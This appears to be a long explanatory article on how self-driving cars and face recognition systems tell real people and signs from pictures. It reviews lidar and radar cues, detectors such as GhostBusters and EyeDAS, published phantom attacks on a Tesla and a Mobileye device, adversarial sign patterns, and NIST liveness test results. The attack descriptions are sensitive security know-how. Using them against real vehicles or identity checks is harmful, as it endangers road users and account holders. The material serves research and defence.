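Lidar measures distance directly, and its error grows much more slowly with range than stereo's does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits lidar with millimetre precision, but precision of a few centimetres would be enough to distinguish a rounded body from a flat print if enough pulses hit the object.

The number of lidar pulses that hit an object falls quickly with distance. If a lidar sends one pulse every 0.2 degrees in each direction, about 170 will hit a person 20 metres away, treated as a rectangle 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide. That is enough to show the shape of the chest and perhaps the gap between the legs. At 100 metres only about seven will hit, which is too few to show what the object is.

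A person standing in front of a wall also blocks some of the lidar's pulses, leaving a person-shaped gap in its record of the wall, which a poster does not. Neither check can tell a mannequin from a person or a real stop sign from a printed copy on its own post, and reflections in glass can still add false bodies to the record.

Radar can measure how different parts of an object move. A walking person's arms and legs move at different speeds from their chest, so their echo contains a spread of speeds, while a person printed on the side of a bus moves only at the speed of the bus. Someone standing still at the kerb doesn't produce this spread either. The metal side of a bus also reflects radar far more strongly than a human body, so its echo can drown out that of a person close to it. A paper poster or thin plastic sheet may return almost nothing, but the lack of a strong echo is only weak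 evidence of a picture, because a person standing still may not return one either.

### Surface, light and surroundings

At 20 metres, one pixel of the camera in the stereo example covers 2 centimetres of the bus. Ink dots and the weave of cloth are much smaller than that, so fine texture can't distinguish a good print from a person. Larger faults can reveal a depiction, such as a window frame that cuts through a printed face or bricks that show through a projected sign.

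Lighting helps most with projections and screens, because they emit light, while people and ordinary signs mostly reflect it. A printed photograph of a person also reflects light, but the shadows on the face keep the same direction as when the photograph was taken, and the figure casts no shadow on the road. Both shadow clues are faint on a cloudy day.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) measures how well software can detect emitted light. Its test displays use near-infrared light, which a camera can register but people can't see, so their patterns aren't depictions. A simple program searched images for connected patches close to maximum brightness in all three colours. On stop signs it found 79% of the displays by day and 99% at night. On 30 km/h signs it found 78% and 89%, though with two other displays the daytime rate fell to 66% and 55%. False alarms occurred in no more than 0.03% of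 images. But a car might record 100 images of one stop sign as it approaches, and if the errors were independent, up to about 3% of approaches would include a false alarm. Software should detect emitted light in several images before it rejects a sign.

*bAdvertisement* analysed several object detectors and found that they ignored both a sign's colour and its context, meaning what surrounds it. A map can supply some of that context. Waymo uses its detailed maps as another input alongside the sensors, so a stop sign in the middle of a mapped stretch of open road would be suspicious. But it could also be a temporary sign at roadworks, which Waymo wants its cars to recognise in real time. Context helps even less with people, because they can turn up anywhere.

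### Behaviour over time

A person printed on the side of a bus can travel at 40 km/h without moving their legs. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built PercepGuard to check for this kind of mismatch between appearance and motion. It predicts an object's class from how the detector's boxes around it move and change shape, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. In real-world tests with adversarial patterns on screens and projectors, it caught 96% of attacks on average.

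Other researchers found weaker results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) gives PercepGuard an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector label cars as pedestrians. This was not a neutral or exact replication, because the paper proposes a rival defence, which scored slightly higher, and the researchers had to build their own test sequences. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes, because the attack shifted the boxes slightly without changing any object's class.

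The class doesn't change with a poster either. As a car approaches, the box around a man printed on a parked bus grows much like the box around a real man standing still. This movement fits the detector's label, so PercepGuard doesn't flag it. The check is more likely to help once the bus drives off.

### Why a car may brake even when its sensors disagree

Levy, Nassi and colleagues (2022) say in *EyeDAS* that carmakers follow a "safety first" policy, under which a car treats an object as real even if only one sensor has detected it. If the camera software reported a person where lidar showed a flat surface, the car would still treat the person as real. They point out that Teslas with radar and ultrasonic sensors had still stopped for pictures. Power Systems Design attributes the same view to researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, where Levy and colleagues work.

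This is an inference from the cars' behaviour, which could have another explanation. Ultrasonic sensors work only within a few metres, and radar software often ignores objects that aren't moving, so the other sensors may have provided no evidence against the camera. In that case, there was no disagreement for a policy to resolve.

Such a policy can still be rational. As with the mannequin, if missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, braking is the better choice once the probability of a real person in the car's path exceeds about 0.1%. Evidence from a second sensor has to be extremely strong to lower the probability below that.

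Take the street with 99 real people for every poster. Before the lidar reading, the odds that a detected figure is real are 99 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much more often the lidar reports "flat" for real people than for pictures:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid \text{flat})}{P(\text{picture}\mid \text{flat})}=99\times\frac{P(\text{flat}\mid \text{real})}{P(\text{flat}\mid \text{picture})}$$

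Suppose the lidar reports "flat" for 95% of pictures and, by mistake, for 1% of real people. A "flat" reading then lowers the odds that the person is real from 99:1 to 99:95, or a probability of about 51%, so the car should still brake. For this one reading to lower the probability below 0.1%, the lidar would have to report "flat" about 99,000 times as often for pictures as for people.

Three independent cues of that quality would be enough, since together they would reduce the probability to about 0.01%. But real cues are rarely independent. A person leaning against a wall looks nearly flat to stereo cameras, shows almost no parallax and leaves little gap for lidar to detect, all because they are so close to the wall.

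Stopping too often also has drawbacks. A car that brakes whenever the probability of a real person is just above 0.1% will make almost 1,000 needless stops for every stop for a real person. eMove360 notes that false activations reduce drivers' confidence and can endanger the traffic behind. The article also promotes thermal cameras, but the L9 crash in Hubei supports its point about the traffic behind. Drivers who lose confidence may switch the function off, which also removes its protection for real pedestrians.

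The threshold should therefore change with the situation. If failing to brake for a real pedestrian is only 50 times as harmful as a sudden stop on a busy expressway, the car should brake hard when the probability that the pedestrian is real exceeds about 2%. Braking gently at first is often better than braking hard or not at all, because it does little harm and gives the software time to measure a cue such as the 8 pixels of parallax in the parked bus example.

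### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar?

The best-known argument against extra sensors is that they can disagree with the cameras. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive suggested adding lidar to self-driving cars, since a solid-state unit costs $500. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention", according to Teslarati. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked, adding that Tesla's safety had improved once it relied on cameras alone. Electrek (2025) reports that Tesla had begun removing radar by May 2021, and that some of its engineers had reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep it.

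According to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called cameras the obvious solution at a conference on 29 January 2026 and dismissed the need for additional sensors such as lidar. His argument has some merit. People drive by sight and rarely brake for posters, so the light reaching a driver must contain enough information to tell pictures from real objects, at least in good conditions. The Cybertruck that stopped for a painted wall also had only cameras.

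Waymo took the opposite position in August 2026. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company found while training its models that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that better AI can't fully make up for inadequate sensing. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had favoured Waymo's approach in June 2025, saying that lidar still works where a camera is "completely blinded" (Fortune, 2025).

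Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, concedes in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. But he argues that a system with weak sensing stops improving well before it becomes much safer than a human, citing the examples of a pedestrian in a dust storm and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk acknowledged a similar problem in October 2026, when he said that hard-to-see pets limit Tesla's robotaxis at night. Electrek published both articles and is openly critical of Tesla's strategy.

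Most of Waymo's examples concern real people whom a camera misses, so they don't show how much lidar reduces braking for pictures. Musk's question is more relevant, but weighing each sensor's reading by its reliability, as in the calculation above, is a better answer than choosing one sensor. Dolgov says that Waymo processes each sensor's data separately and then fuses the results into a single view. Such a system doesn't need a fixed rule about which sensor to trust, but it must learn from training examples that a person-like image on a flat surface is probably a picture. If the training labels mark posters as people, adding lidar data won't correct them.

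Crash records can't settle the matter either. Electrek reports that over 220 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 driverless miles, mostly at low speed in small areas. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its whole system works well, but its maps, software and operating areas also differ from Tesla's. Neither company's figures count needless stops for pictures.

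Lidar helps identify a picture of a person at short or medium range because it can measure solidity where stereo can't, but it adds little for signs. The Waymo taxis that stopped for the sign on Jason Carr's shirt had lidar, which would have found a solid body behind it. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes how attackers can mislead cameras and lidar together, so agreement between the two doesn't prove that an object is there.

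### GhostBusters

The most detailed attempt to combine cues from a camera alone is GhostBusters, which Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, designed to reject phantom road signs. When a detector finds a sign, GhostBusters passes different parts of the evidence to four small neural networks:

- **Context:** this network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
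- **Surface:** this one receives the sign in full colour and looks for unrealistic material, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
- **Light:** its input is the brightness of each pixel, which can reveal that a sign is glowing.
- **Depth:** its input is optical flow, a map of how far each part of the image has moved between frames. While the car is moving, this contains parallax.

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It receives the four experts' internal activations, which contain more detail than a real-or-fake verdict from each. An earlier version, *Phantom of the ADAS* (January 2020), used only context, surface and light.

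The experts are separate because one large network might rely almost entirely on the easiest cue. Projected signs usually glow, so a single network could learn to check little besides brightness and then miss a phantom with normal brightness. With four experts, the other three may still detect it.

The researchers collected data by driving around city streets at night with a dashcam, then driving past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. They trained on 20,432 images and tested on 5,108. They also trained the context network on 20,658 road images with the centre masked out, only some of which had shown a sign there.

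GhostBusters, which combines four experts, detected 99.4% of the phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained for the same task. Neither rejected any real signs, an error more dangerous than missing a phantom. Across seven sign detectors, GhostBusters cut the average success rate of phantoms from about 90% to less than 1%. It needed only 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics card.

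These are excellent results for a narrow task. GhostBusters checks only signs, so it has not learned to judge whether a person or vehicle is real. The real signs came from night drives, and the light cue is probably much weaker by day. The phantoms were all projections. The stop sign on Weedman's billboard was printed, so it would have had ordinary brightness and a smooth surface, and only context and depth would have been left to identify it as a picture. Depth could help even though real signs are flat, because a sign on a post shifts against its background, while a printed one doesn't shift against the billboard.

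The researchers' data split may also have made the test easier. They trained the networks on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. If frames from the same drive, or phantoms on the same wall, were in both sets, the networks could have done well partly by recognising places from the training images. A stronger test would use new streets and surfaces.

The count of zero false positives should also be read cautiously, because the researchers chose the decision threshold to produce it. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs and each had been an independent test, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, or one real sign in 1,700.

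### Later detectors

Levy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on GhostBusters, extended the idea to people, vehicles and animals. Their system, EyeDAS, compares successive images of a detected object and its immediate surroundings. Four simple models measure changes in blur, sharpness, colour and edges, and a classifier combines their scores. A real object usually produces larger changes than a picture does, because it moves or the background shifts behind it. EyeDAS needs about 220 milliseconds to decide, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres.

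The EyeDAS study took 2,000 objects from seven dashcam videos on YouTube, each filmed in a different city. About 5% were pictures on billboards. Seven ordinary object detectors accepted between 71% and 100% of the test pictures as real objects. With EyeDAS, the share accepted fell to 2.4%, and EyeDAS didn't reject any real objects.

All the published percentages for pictures fit a test set of 42, so the 2.4% that EyeDAS missed would be a single picture, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12% or 13%. That result uses the threshold at which no real object is rejected, so the 0% rejection rate for real objects is true by construction. At the default threshold, EyeDAS caught every picture but rejected 3.2% of real objects, which is far too many for a car.

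When Levy and colleagues trained EyeDAS only on people and set the threshold to keep every real object, it accepted about 25% of pictured vehicles and animals as real. This result doesn't clearly support their conclusion that EyeDAS works regardless of the type of object. They acknowledge that it may perform poorly in dim light, at low resolution, or when neither the object nor its background moves. It could also mistake the picture on a video billboard for a real object, because that picture changes from frame to frame too.

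Most later detectors address a different error, in which an attack makes the software give an object the wrong label:

- Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, check an object's label against its estimated components. A good photograph of a person also has a head, arms and legs in the right places.
- Yu, Li and colleagues, in *PhySense*, combine several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects while trying to stay fast enough for driving.
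- *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) uses a language model to look for inconsistencies in time, space and context. In one case, an attack changed a stop sign's label to a speed limit after three frames, and the model still slowed the car. A stop sign on a billboard keeps the same label throughout, so only its context could reveal the problem.
- *AD²* (2026) compares overlapping cameras and successive frames to find adversarial changes. A poster looks consistent in both comparisons because it is really there, as a poster.

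These systems may make cars harder to attack, but success against wrong labels is little evidence that they would reject a correctly labelled picture.

A filter that rejects pictures needs a much larger test than those in these studies. Suppose 5% of detected people are pictures, roughly the proportion of pictures in the EyeDAS data, and that ignoring a real person is 1,000 times as harmful as reacting to a picture. For every 1,000 detections, a filter that catches 97.6% of pictures prevents about 49 needless reactions. It does more harm than good if it rejects more than about one real person in 19,000. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below that, researchers would need to test it on about 58,000 real people without a mistake. The EyeDAS test had about 1,740 real objects of all kinds. Until a large enough test exists, it would be safer to let a filter soften the car's braking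 than to let it cancel the braking.

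## What have deliberate attacks shown?

GhostBusters grew out of the same team's work on attacks. Nassi and colleagues had made two commercial products react to phantoms: a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but can't brake or steer. In tests like these, researchers choose the picture and when it appears, so they can be much surer than with owners' videos that it caused the reaction. But a team looking for a failure needs to find only one, so its results don't show how often ordinary pictures cause failures.

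### A projected pedestrian

With permission from the local authorities, the researchers closed a road and projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the surface ahead of the Tesla. The car was travelling at 18 mph on cruise control. Its screen showed a person, and the car braked to 14 mph by itself.

The car evidently treated the picture as an obstacle, but it slowed by only 4 mph, which is unlikely to cause a crash at that speed. We can't infer what it would have done at 70 mph. This was a demonstration rather than a long series of trials, so we can't tell from it how often the car would brake. The projections worked only in the dark, because daylight would have made them too faint.

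The Tesla also followed projected lane markings towards the wrong side of the road, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. Real lane markings are flat, like real road signs, so measuring depth would not have exposed the projected ones.

Ben-Gurion University, the researchers' university, republished an Ars Technica article as *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*. Its writer was sceptical about the danger, thought the Tesla had mostly responded reasonably, and noted that in the lane test the car's owner had braked and taken over, as drivers are supposed to. The article also gives a reason to doubt that drivers will do so: in a 2019 survey, nearly half thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on, and 6% thought they could take a nap.

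Relying on the driver also works better for steering than for braking. An attentive driver can correct a car that is drifting out of its lane, but gets no warning before the car brakes needlessly, as in the L9 crash.

### A stop sign inside an advert

The team's next Tesla had a newer computer, Hardware 3. *Demo*, a short 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes a test on a campus road. The team used a television in place of a digital billboard because they didn't want to hack a real one. It played a McDonald's advert that they had edited to show a stop sign for a fraction of a second. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road.

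The car's display showed a stop sign, so the car probably wasn't just stopping for the television. The workshop paper doesn't mention a drive past the unaltered advert, which would have been a useful check. The researchers believed the attack would also work with a billboard beside a highway, but they did not test this.

Because the sign appears so briefly, the driver may not notice it and may not know why the car stopped. Carmakers could make their software wait until a sign has been in view for longer before reacting. That would defeat the briefest phantoms, but it would delay the response to real signs and would not help against a printed billboard.

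Nassi and colleagues conclude that the Model X prioritizes its camera over its radar and ultrasonic sensors. The stop sign test barely supports this conclusion, because those sensors can't read signs.

### Mobileye and the printed advert

For *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and three colleagues investigated how the Mobileye 630 PRO recognises signs. They drove towards projected signs on a closed road, and the device recognised all of them as signs, including some in colours that real signs never have. As with the signs on tree leaves, a driver would have seen at once that something was wrong.

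The team then drove behind a car with a printed lottery advert on its back, in a closed car park. The device read one of the winning numbers as a 30 km/h speed limit and another as a 50 km/h limit. The researchers had altered the first number, but the second was in the original advert, so an ordinary advert was enough to cause a false reading without an attacker.

People looking at the advert would see lottery numbers, not pictures of speed limit signs, so these numbers are lookalikes, although the researchers call them phantoms. The signs on the leaves are better evidence that the device confuses pictures with real signs.

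The researchers write that an advert like this could make cars slow down or speed up. The device they tested cannot change a car's speed, and only gave a false speed limit to a driver, who could look at the road and ignore it. The same misreading would matter more in a car that uses signs to control its speed.

They also argue that mistaking a person in a bus advert for a real one makes little difference, since the car has to avoid the bus anyway. This is true of a bus directly ahead in the same lane. But a car can usually drive past a bus at a stop, and it may brake if it detects a person who seems to be standing beside the bus.

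One remedy they propose suits road signs well. Road authorities would print a code on each sign stating its location and content. Cars would use the code to check whether an authority put the sign there, and would ignore any sign without a valid one. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the check by falsifying the car's GPS position. Authorities would also have to add codes to every sign, including temporary ones at roadworks, before cars could safely ignore signs without them.

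### How the companies responded

The researchers reported their first results to Tesla and Mobileye between May and October 2019 through the companies' bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding security flaws. Threatpost had not heard back from either company when it published its article, so its account of their replies comes from the researchers.

Mobileye reportedly said that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw". The device had seen an image of a street sign, and the company considered it right to accept it. This view requires the device only to recognise what an image shows, which is defensible for a device that displays a speed limit to a human driver, but much less so for a system that brakes. The researchers agreed that phantoms weren't a security vulnerability in the usual sense, and blamed the way developers train detectors.

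Tesla declined to comment on the first results because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to use an experimental stop sign function. The objection was fair for the stop sign results, which the team left out of its paper at the time. It doesn't apply to the other results, because the researchers said they had not influenced how the car braked for the pedestrian or followed the lane markings.

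Tesla responded differently after the test with the newer computer, telling the researchers that Autopilot was only for "a fully attentive driver" who was ready to take over, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a republished WIRED article from 2020. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people don't give the road their full attention while using Autopilot.

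Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at the driverless taxi company Cruise, told WIRED that these attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because those cars have lidar. His argument is strong for the projected pedestrian, since lidar would have detected nothing standing on the road, but weaker for the stop sign, because real stop signs are also flat.

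The team had not tested any car with lidar, so neither side had direct evidence. Nassi warned that a car that ignores everything its other sensors can't confirm "will probably have some accidents". Miller answered that driverless cars with lidar had solved that problem, but the article includes no figures to support this.

*Cross-Modal Phantom*, a later paper, showed that false camera and lidar data can make a model that combines the two detect pedestrians and vehicles that aren't there. In the successful attacks, the model's average confidence was 0.56 for pedestrians and 0.75 for vehicles. The researchers simulated the false data and inserted them into the model's input, so they didn't show that the attack works on a car. An ordinary picture can't create false lidar data of this kind, so the result does little to weaken Miller's point about projected pedestrians.

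### How phantoms differ from adversarial patterns

Most research on fooling car cameras uses adversarial patterns, which make a model mislabel objects. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers altered speed limit signs in small ways that people would be unlikely to notice. A commercial system consistently misread these physical signs in real driving conditions.

A phantom is an ordinary picture of an object. The Tesla correctly recognized a pedestrian in the projection but treated that pedestrian as present. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) similarly describes phantoms as plausible false features that exploit a model's intended behavior rather than a vulnerability in it.

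Researchers who study adversarial patterns may count an image as a failure if people can recognise what it depicts. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted images that cars would read as traffic signs but people would take for logos or graffiti. They criticised an earlier method because 68% of the participants in their user study identified its images as traffic signs, a standard by which the stop sign in the McDonald's advert would not count as an attack.

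An adversarial pattern often relies on quirks of the model it was designed against, so it may not work on another one. But any competent detector should classify a clear picture of a stop sign as a stop sign. A car's resistance to adversarial patterns is therefore only weak evidence that it would distinguish a picture from a real sign.

Some attacks have features of both. *PHANTOM* (2025) used distorted road art that looks like a vehicle from the right viewpoint, and object detectors reported vehicles that weren't there. The detectors seemed to respond mainly to details such as the wheels and rear edges, which suggests that a picture doesn't have to be convincing as a whole to fool them. The tests covered only detectors, without the tracking and other checks in a production car.

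### Tests of recent cars

*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested academic models, not Tesla's software, though it describes a Tesla Model Y as the victim's vehicle. A dashcam in the car sent video to a computer running the models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that only two of six earlier studies of printed attacks on sign recognition had tested a commercial car, and each had tested just one model. They tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and presented their study at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

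Researchers used adversarial patterns from three earlier studies to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from cars. The attacks failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. They worked every time for the other two, both of which targeted the same car's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies, which had mostly tested academic models.

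The researchers made only three runs for each combination, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A pattern that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one of every eight such tests. Still, 28 failures out of 30 are good evidence that these patterns don't work reliably on commercial cars in general.

These patterns hid real signs, so the results don't show how the cars would respond to phantoms. The comparison runs with unaltered signs are more relevant. The cars recognised those signs every time, although the researchers had put them up on the car park roof themselves and no map could have listed them. Accepting them was reasonable, because they looked like proper signs in proper positions, but it means the cars didn't need a map to confirm that a sign belonged there.

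Three of the four cars also kept signs in memory after they were no longer visible. The researchers briefly showed a sign to a stationary car, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. The car discarded the sign only after passing that place. This is useful when a lorry blocks the view of a real sign, but it also means that one brief false detection can have a lasting effect.

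Wang and colleagues worked out how this memory affects attacks. Suppose that a car has $m$ chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that an attack has a probability $x$ of succeeding at each. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time. To make the car report a false sign, it has to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

With five chances, the difference is very large:

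| Success at each chance | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

They applied a version of this calculation to printed attacks from one earlier study, using measurements from six academic detectors. The estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making one appear. The formulas treat the chances as independent, which they probably aren't. A detector that rejects a picture at 30 metres is more likely to reject it at 20 metres too, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, the low success rate for hiding signs doesn't imply that these cars would resist false ones.

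Results from Ma and colleagues support this. Their images made the sign recognition systems of two production cars from leading brands report false signs in 97% of runs. In a simulation, the images also caused a needless emergency stop every time, but the researchers didn't show that the production cars would brake. These images were also adversarial, so the 97% doesn't measure how often ordinary pictures would fool the systems.

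No one seems to have published a repeat of the projected pedestrian test on a current production car. The Tesla in the original test had a computer that was already out of date by late 2020, and a radar that the company later stopped fitting. The Mobileye 630 is an old add-on device, and the company's current systems may not share its faults. But the Li Auto crash in 2024 happened without any attacker, so we can't assume that carmakers had solved the problem by then.

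### Has anyone used a phantom outside research?

In early 2020, the researchers told Threatpost that nobody had yet encountered a phantom attack outside of research. There seems to have been no public report since then of anyone projecting or displaying a picture on a public road to make a car crash. Hackers have broken into electronic billboards, but in no publicly known case did they do so to fool cars.

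People also deceive cars on purpose for other reasons. Jason Carr wore his stop sign shirt to make a video, and Petrík (2026) reports in *Absurdný trend valcuje internet* that some Tesla owners use small plastic heads to fool the cameras inside their own cars.

The lack of known attacks suggests that they are rare but doesn't rule them out. A projected or displayed phantom leaves no physical evidence at the scene, and the driver's report would probably look like any other complaint about needless braking. Still, it would make sense for attacks to be rare, because anyone who wants to cause a crash has simpler methods that don't depend on the victim's software.

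## How do face recognition systems tell a face from a photograph of one?

Makers of face recognition systems have been dealing with pictures for much longer than carmakers have. Someone who holds a customer's photograph up to a banking app may get into the customer's account, while few people have anything to gain from making a stranger's car brake. In the history given in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), the first public dataset dates from 2010 and pairs the real faces of 15 people with printed photographs. Later datasets added faces replayed on screens and people wearing masks.

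Researchers call this task presentation attack detection (PAD), which means checking whether a face or other biometric shown to a sensor belongs to a live person who is present. Companies often call it liveness detection.

### Why a good matcher accepts a good photograph

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is separate from matching, which checks whose face it is. A typical matcher uses a trained network to turn each face image into a list of numbers, so that two images of the same person give similar lists. It accepts the person if the list for the camera image is close enough to a stored one.

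Face recognition networks often compare a live face with a stored passport photograph, so they have to produce nearly the same numbers for a person's face and a printed picture of it. The network therefore can't tell the two apart, and the system needs a separate check that the face is live. The Ningbo camera that picked out Dong Mingzhu's face in a bus advertisement lacked such a check.

A system with both checks lets in an impostor only if both fail to stop the attempt. Suppose the matcher accepts a share $m$ of photographs of the right person and the PAD software misses a share $a$ of them. If these outcomes are independent, the share of photographs that get through is

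$$m\times a$$

With $m$ = 50% and $a$ = 4%, this is 2%. If the developer changes only the matcher, installing a better one that accepts 98% of the photographs, it rises to 3.9%, which makes the system almost twice as easy to fool.

Matching is also the more mature technology. The US Department of Homeland Security tested matching and presentation attack detection (PAD) in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Ten of the 16 matching systems met every minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The same trade publication described PAD as "far worse than matching" in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

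### Texture, movement and depth

Some PAD software, known as passive PAD, examines only the image it receives. It can use fine detail because the face is close to the camera. If a face 15 centimetres wide fills 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.15 millimetres, compared with 2 centimetres for the man on the bus 20 metres away. At 0.15 millimetres per pixel, a camera may pick up the grain of a print. A tablet's pixels are about 0.1 millimetres apart, too fine for this camera to separate, but the mismatch between the tablet's pixel grid and the camera's can produce visible bands called moiré. The software can also look for glare on glass, the edge of the paper or fingers holding it.

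*Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), an overview of the field, describes active PAD apps that change the colour of the phone's screen or prompt the user to perform facial actions. A photograph can't blink, and someone who records a video in advance has to guess which actions the app will request. If the app picks each of three actions at random from a list of four, a recording has a 1 in 64 chance of showing the right sequence. Changing the screen colour requires no effort from the user, and it helps distinguish a face from a photograph because the coloured light should fall less evenly on a rounded face than on a flat print.

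Extra sensors can measure the shape of the face directly. The stereo formula used earlier for the bus shows that this is much easier at arm's length. Suppose two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 1 centimetre apart, and a face is 30 centimetres away. The tip of the nose, about 2 centimetres closer than the cheeks, shifts by 2.4 pixels more than they do. In the car example, the whole depth of a person's body produced a difference of 0.23 pixels, even though the cameras were 30 times further apart. Near-infrared cameras help detect faces replayed on screens, because most screens emit little near-infrared light and the face may hardly appear.

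A mask has the depth of a face and moves with its wearer, so it passes several of these checks. To detect one, the software has to rely more on the mask's material or on the absence of small facial movements, which the mask hides.

All these checks concern what is in front of the camera. An attacker can bypass the camera by feeding a digital video directly into the app, and stopping this requires other security measures.

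### Attacks accepted and real people rejected

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing such detection, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the proportion of attacks of a given kind that the software classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the proportion of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks.

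Most PAD software gives each attempt a score and rejects those above a threshold $T$. If a higher score means a more likely attack, then

$$\text{APCER}(T)=\frac{\text{attacks scoring below }T}{\text{all attacks}},\qquad \text{BPCER}(T)=\frac{\text{real people scoring above }T}{\text{all real people}}$$

Suppose ten real people score 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 40, 55 and 68 out of 100, and ten printed photographs score 35, 45, 60, 65, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 98. The developer can then choose among these results:

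| Threshold | Photographs accepted (APCER) | Real people rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 30% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 70 | 40% | 0% |

Moving the threshold doesn't make the software any better at telling the two groups apart. For that, their scores would have to overlap less.

The right threshold depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose one login attempt in 1,000 is an attack, and the software misses 1% of attacks and rejects 1% of real customers. Out of 100,000 attempts, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but also reject 999 real customers, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. A bank might accept that to protect accounts, while an airport with automatic passport gates would need enough staff to check everyone the gates rejected.

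The standard requires testers to rate each kind of attack separately, and gives an example of why. In the example, two systems face ten kinds of attack. One detects every attempt of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The other detects 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time.

Nobody can list every possible attack, so separate rates can't cover them all. ISO/IEC estimates that known materials alone could yield tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint, and warns that results for one set of attacks can't be assumed to hold for another. A low APCER is therefore evidence about the attacks tested, as those testers made them.

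The 2023 edition also added a measure of the whole system, which sums the share of impostor attacks accepted and the share of genuine users rejected. Counting only accepted attacks would be misleading, because a system that rejected everyone would accept none.

### The NIST evaluation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran the largest public test. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of real people. NIST kept the images secret so that developers couldn't train on them, though all nine categories of attack were publicly known. The test covered only passive software working on ordinary colour images and video, so it gives no evidence about phones that measure depth or apps that ask users to turn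 their heads.

With the threshold set so that each algorithm rejected 1% of real people, the shares of impersonation attacks missed were:

| Kind of attack | Images | Best algorithm | Tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges and hands usually visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
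| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

NIST named only the kinds of presentation attack that several developers' algorithms detected well. For type 1, just over half of the 82 algorithms missed about 90% or more of the attacks. For type 4, the best algorithm would have had to reject 20% of real people to miss only 1% of attacks. So it is fair to say that presentation attack detection works for the best software and ordinary photographs, but not for the field as a whole.

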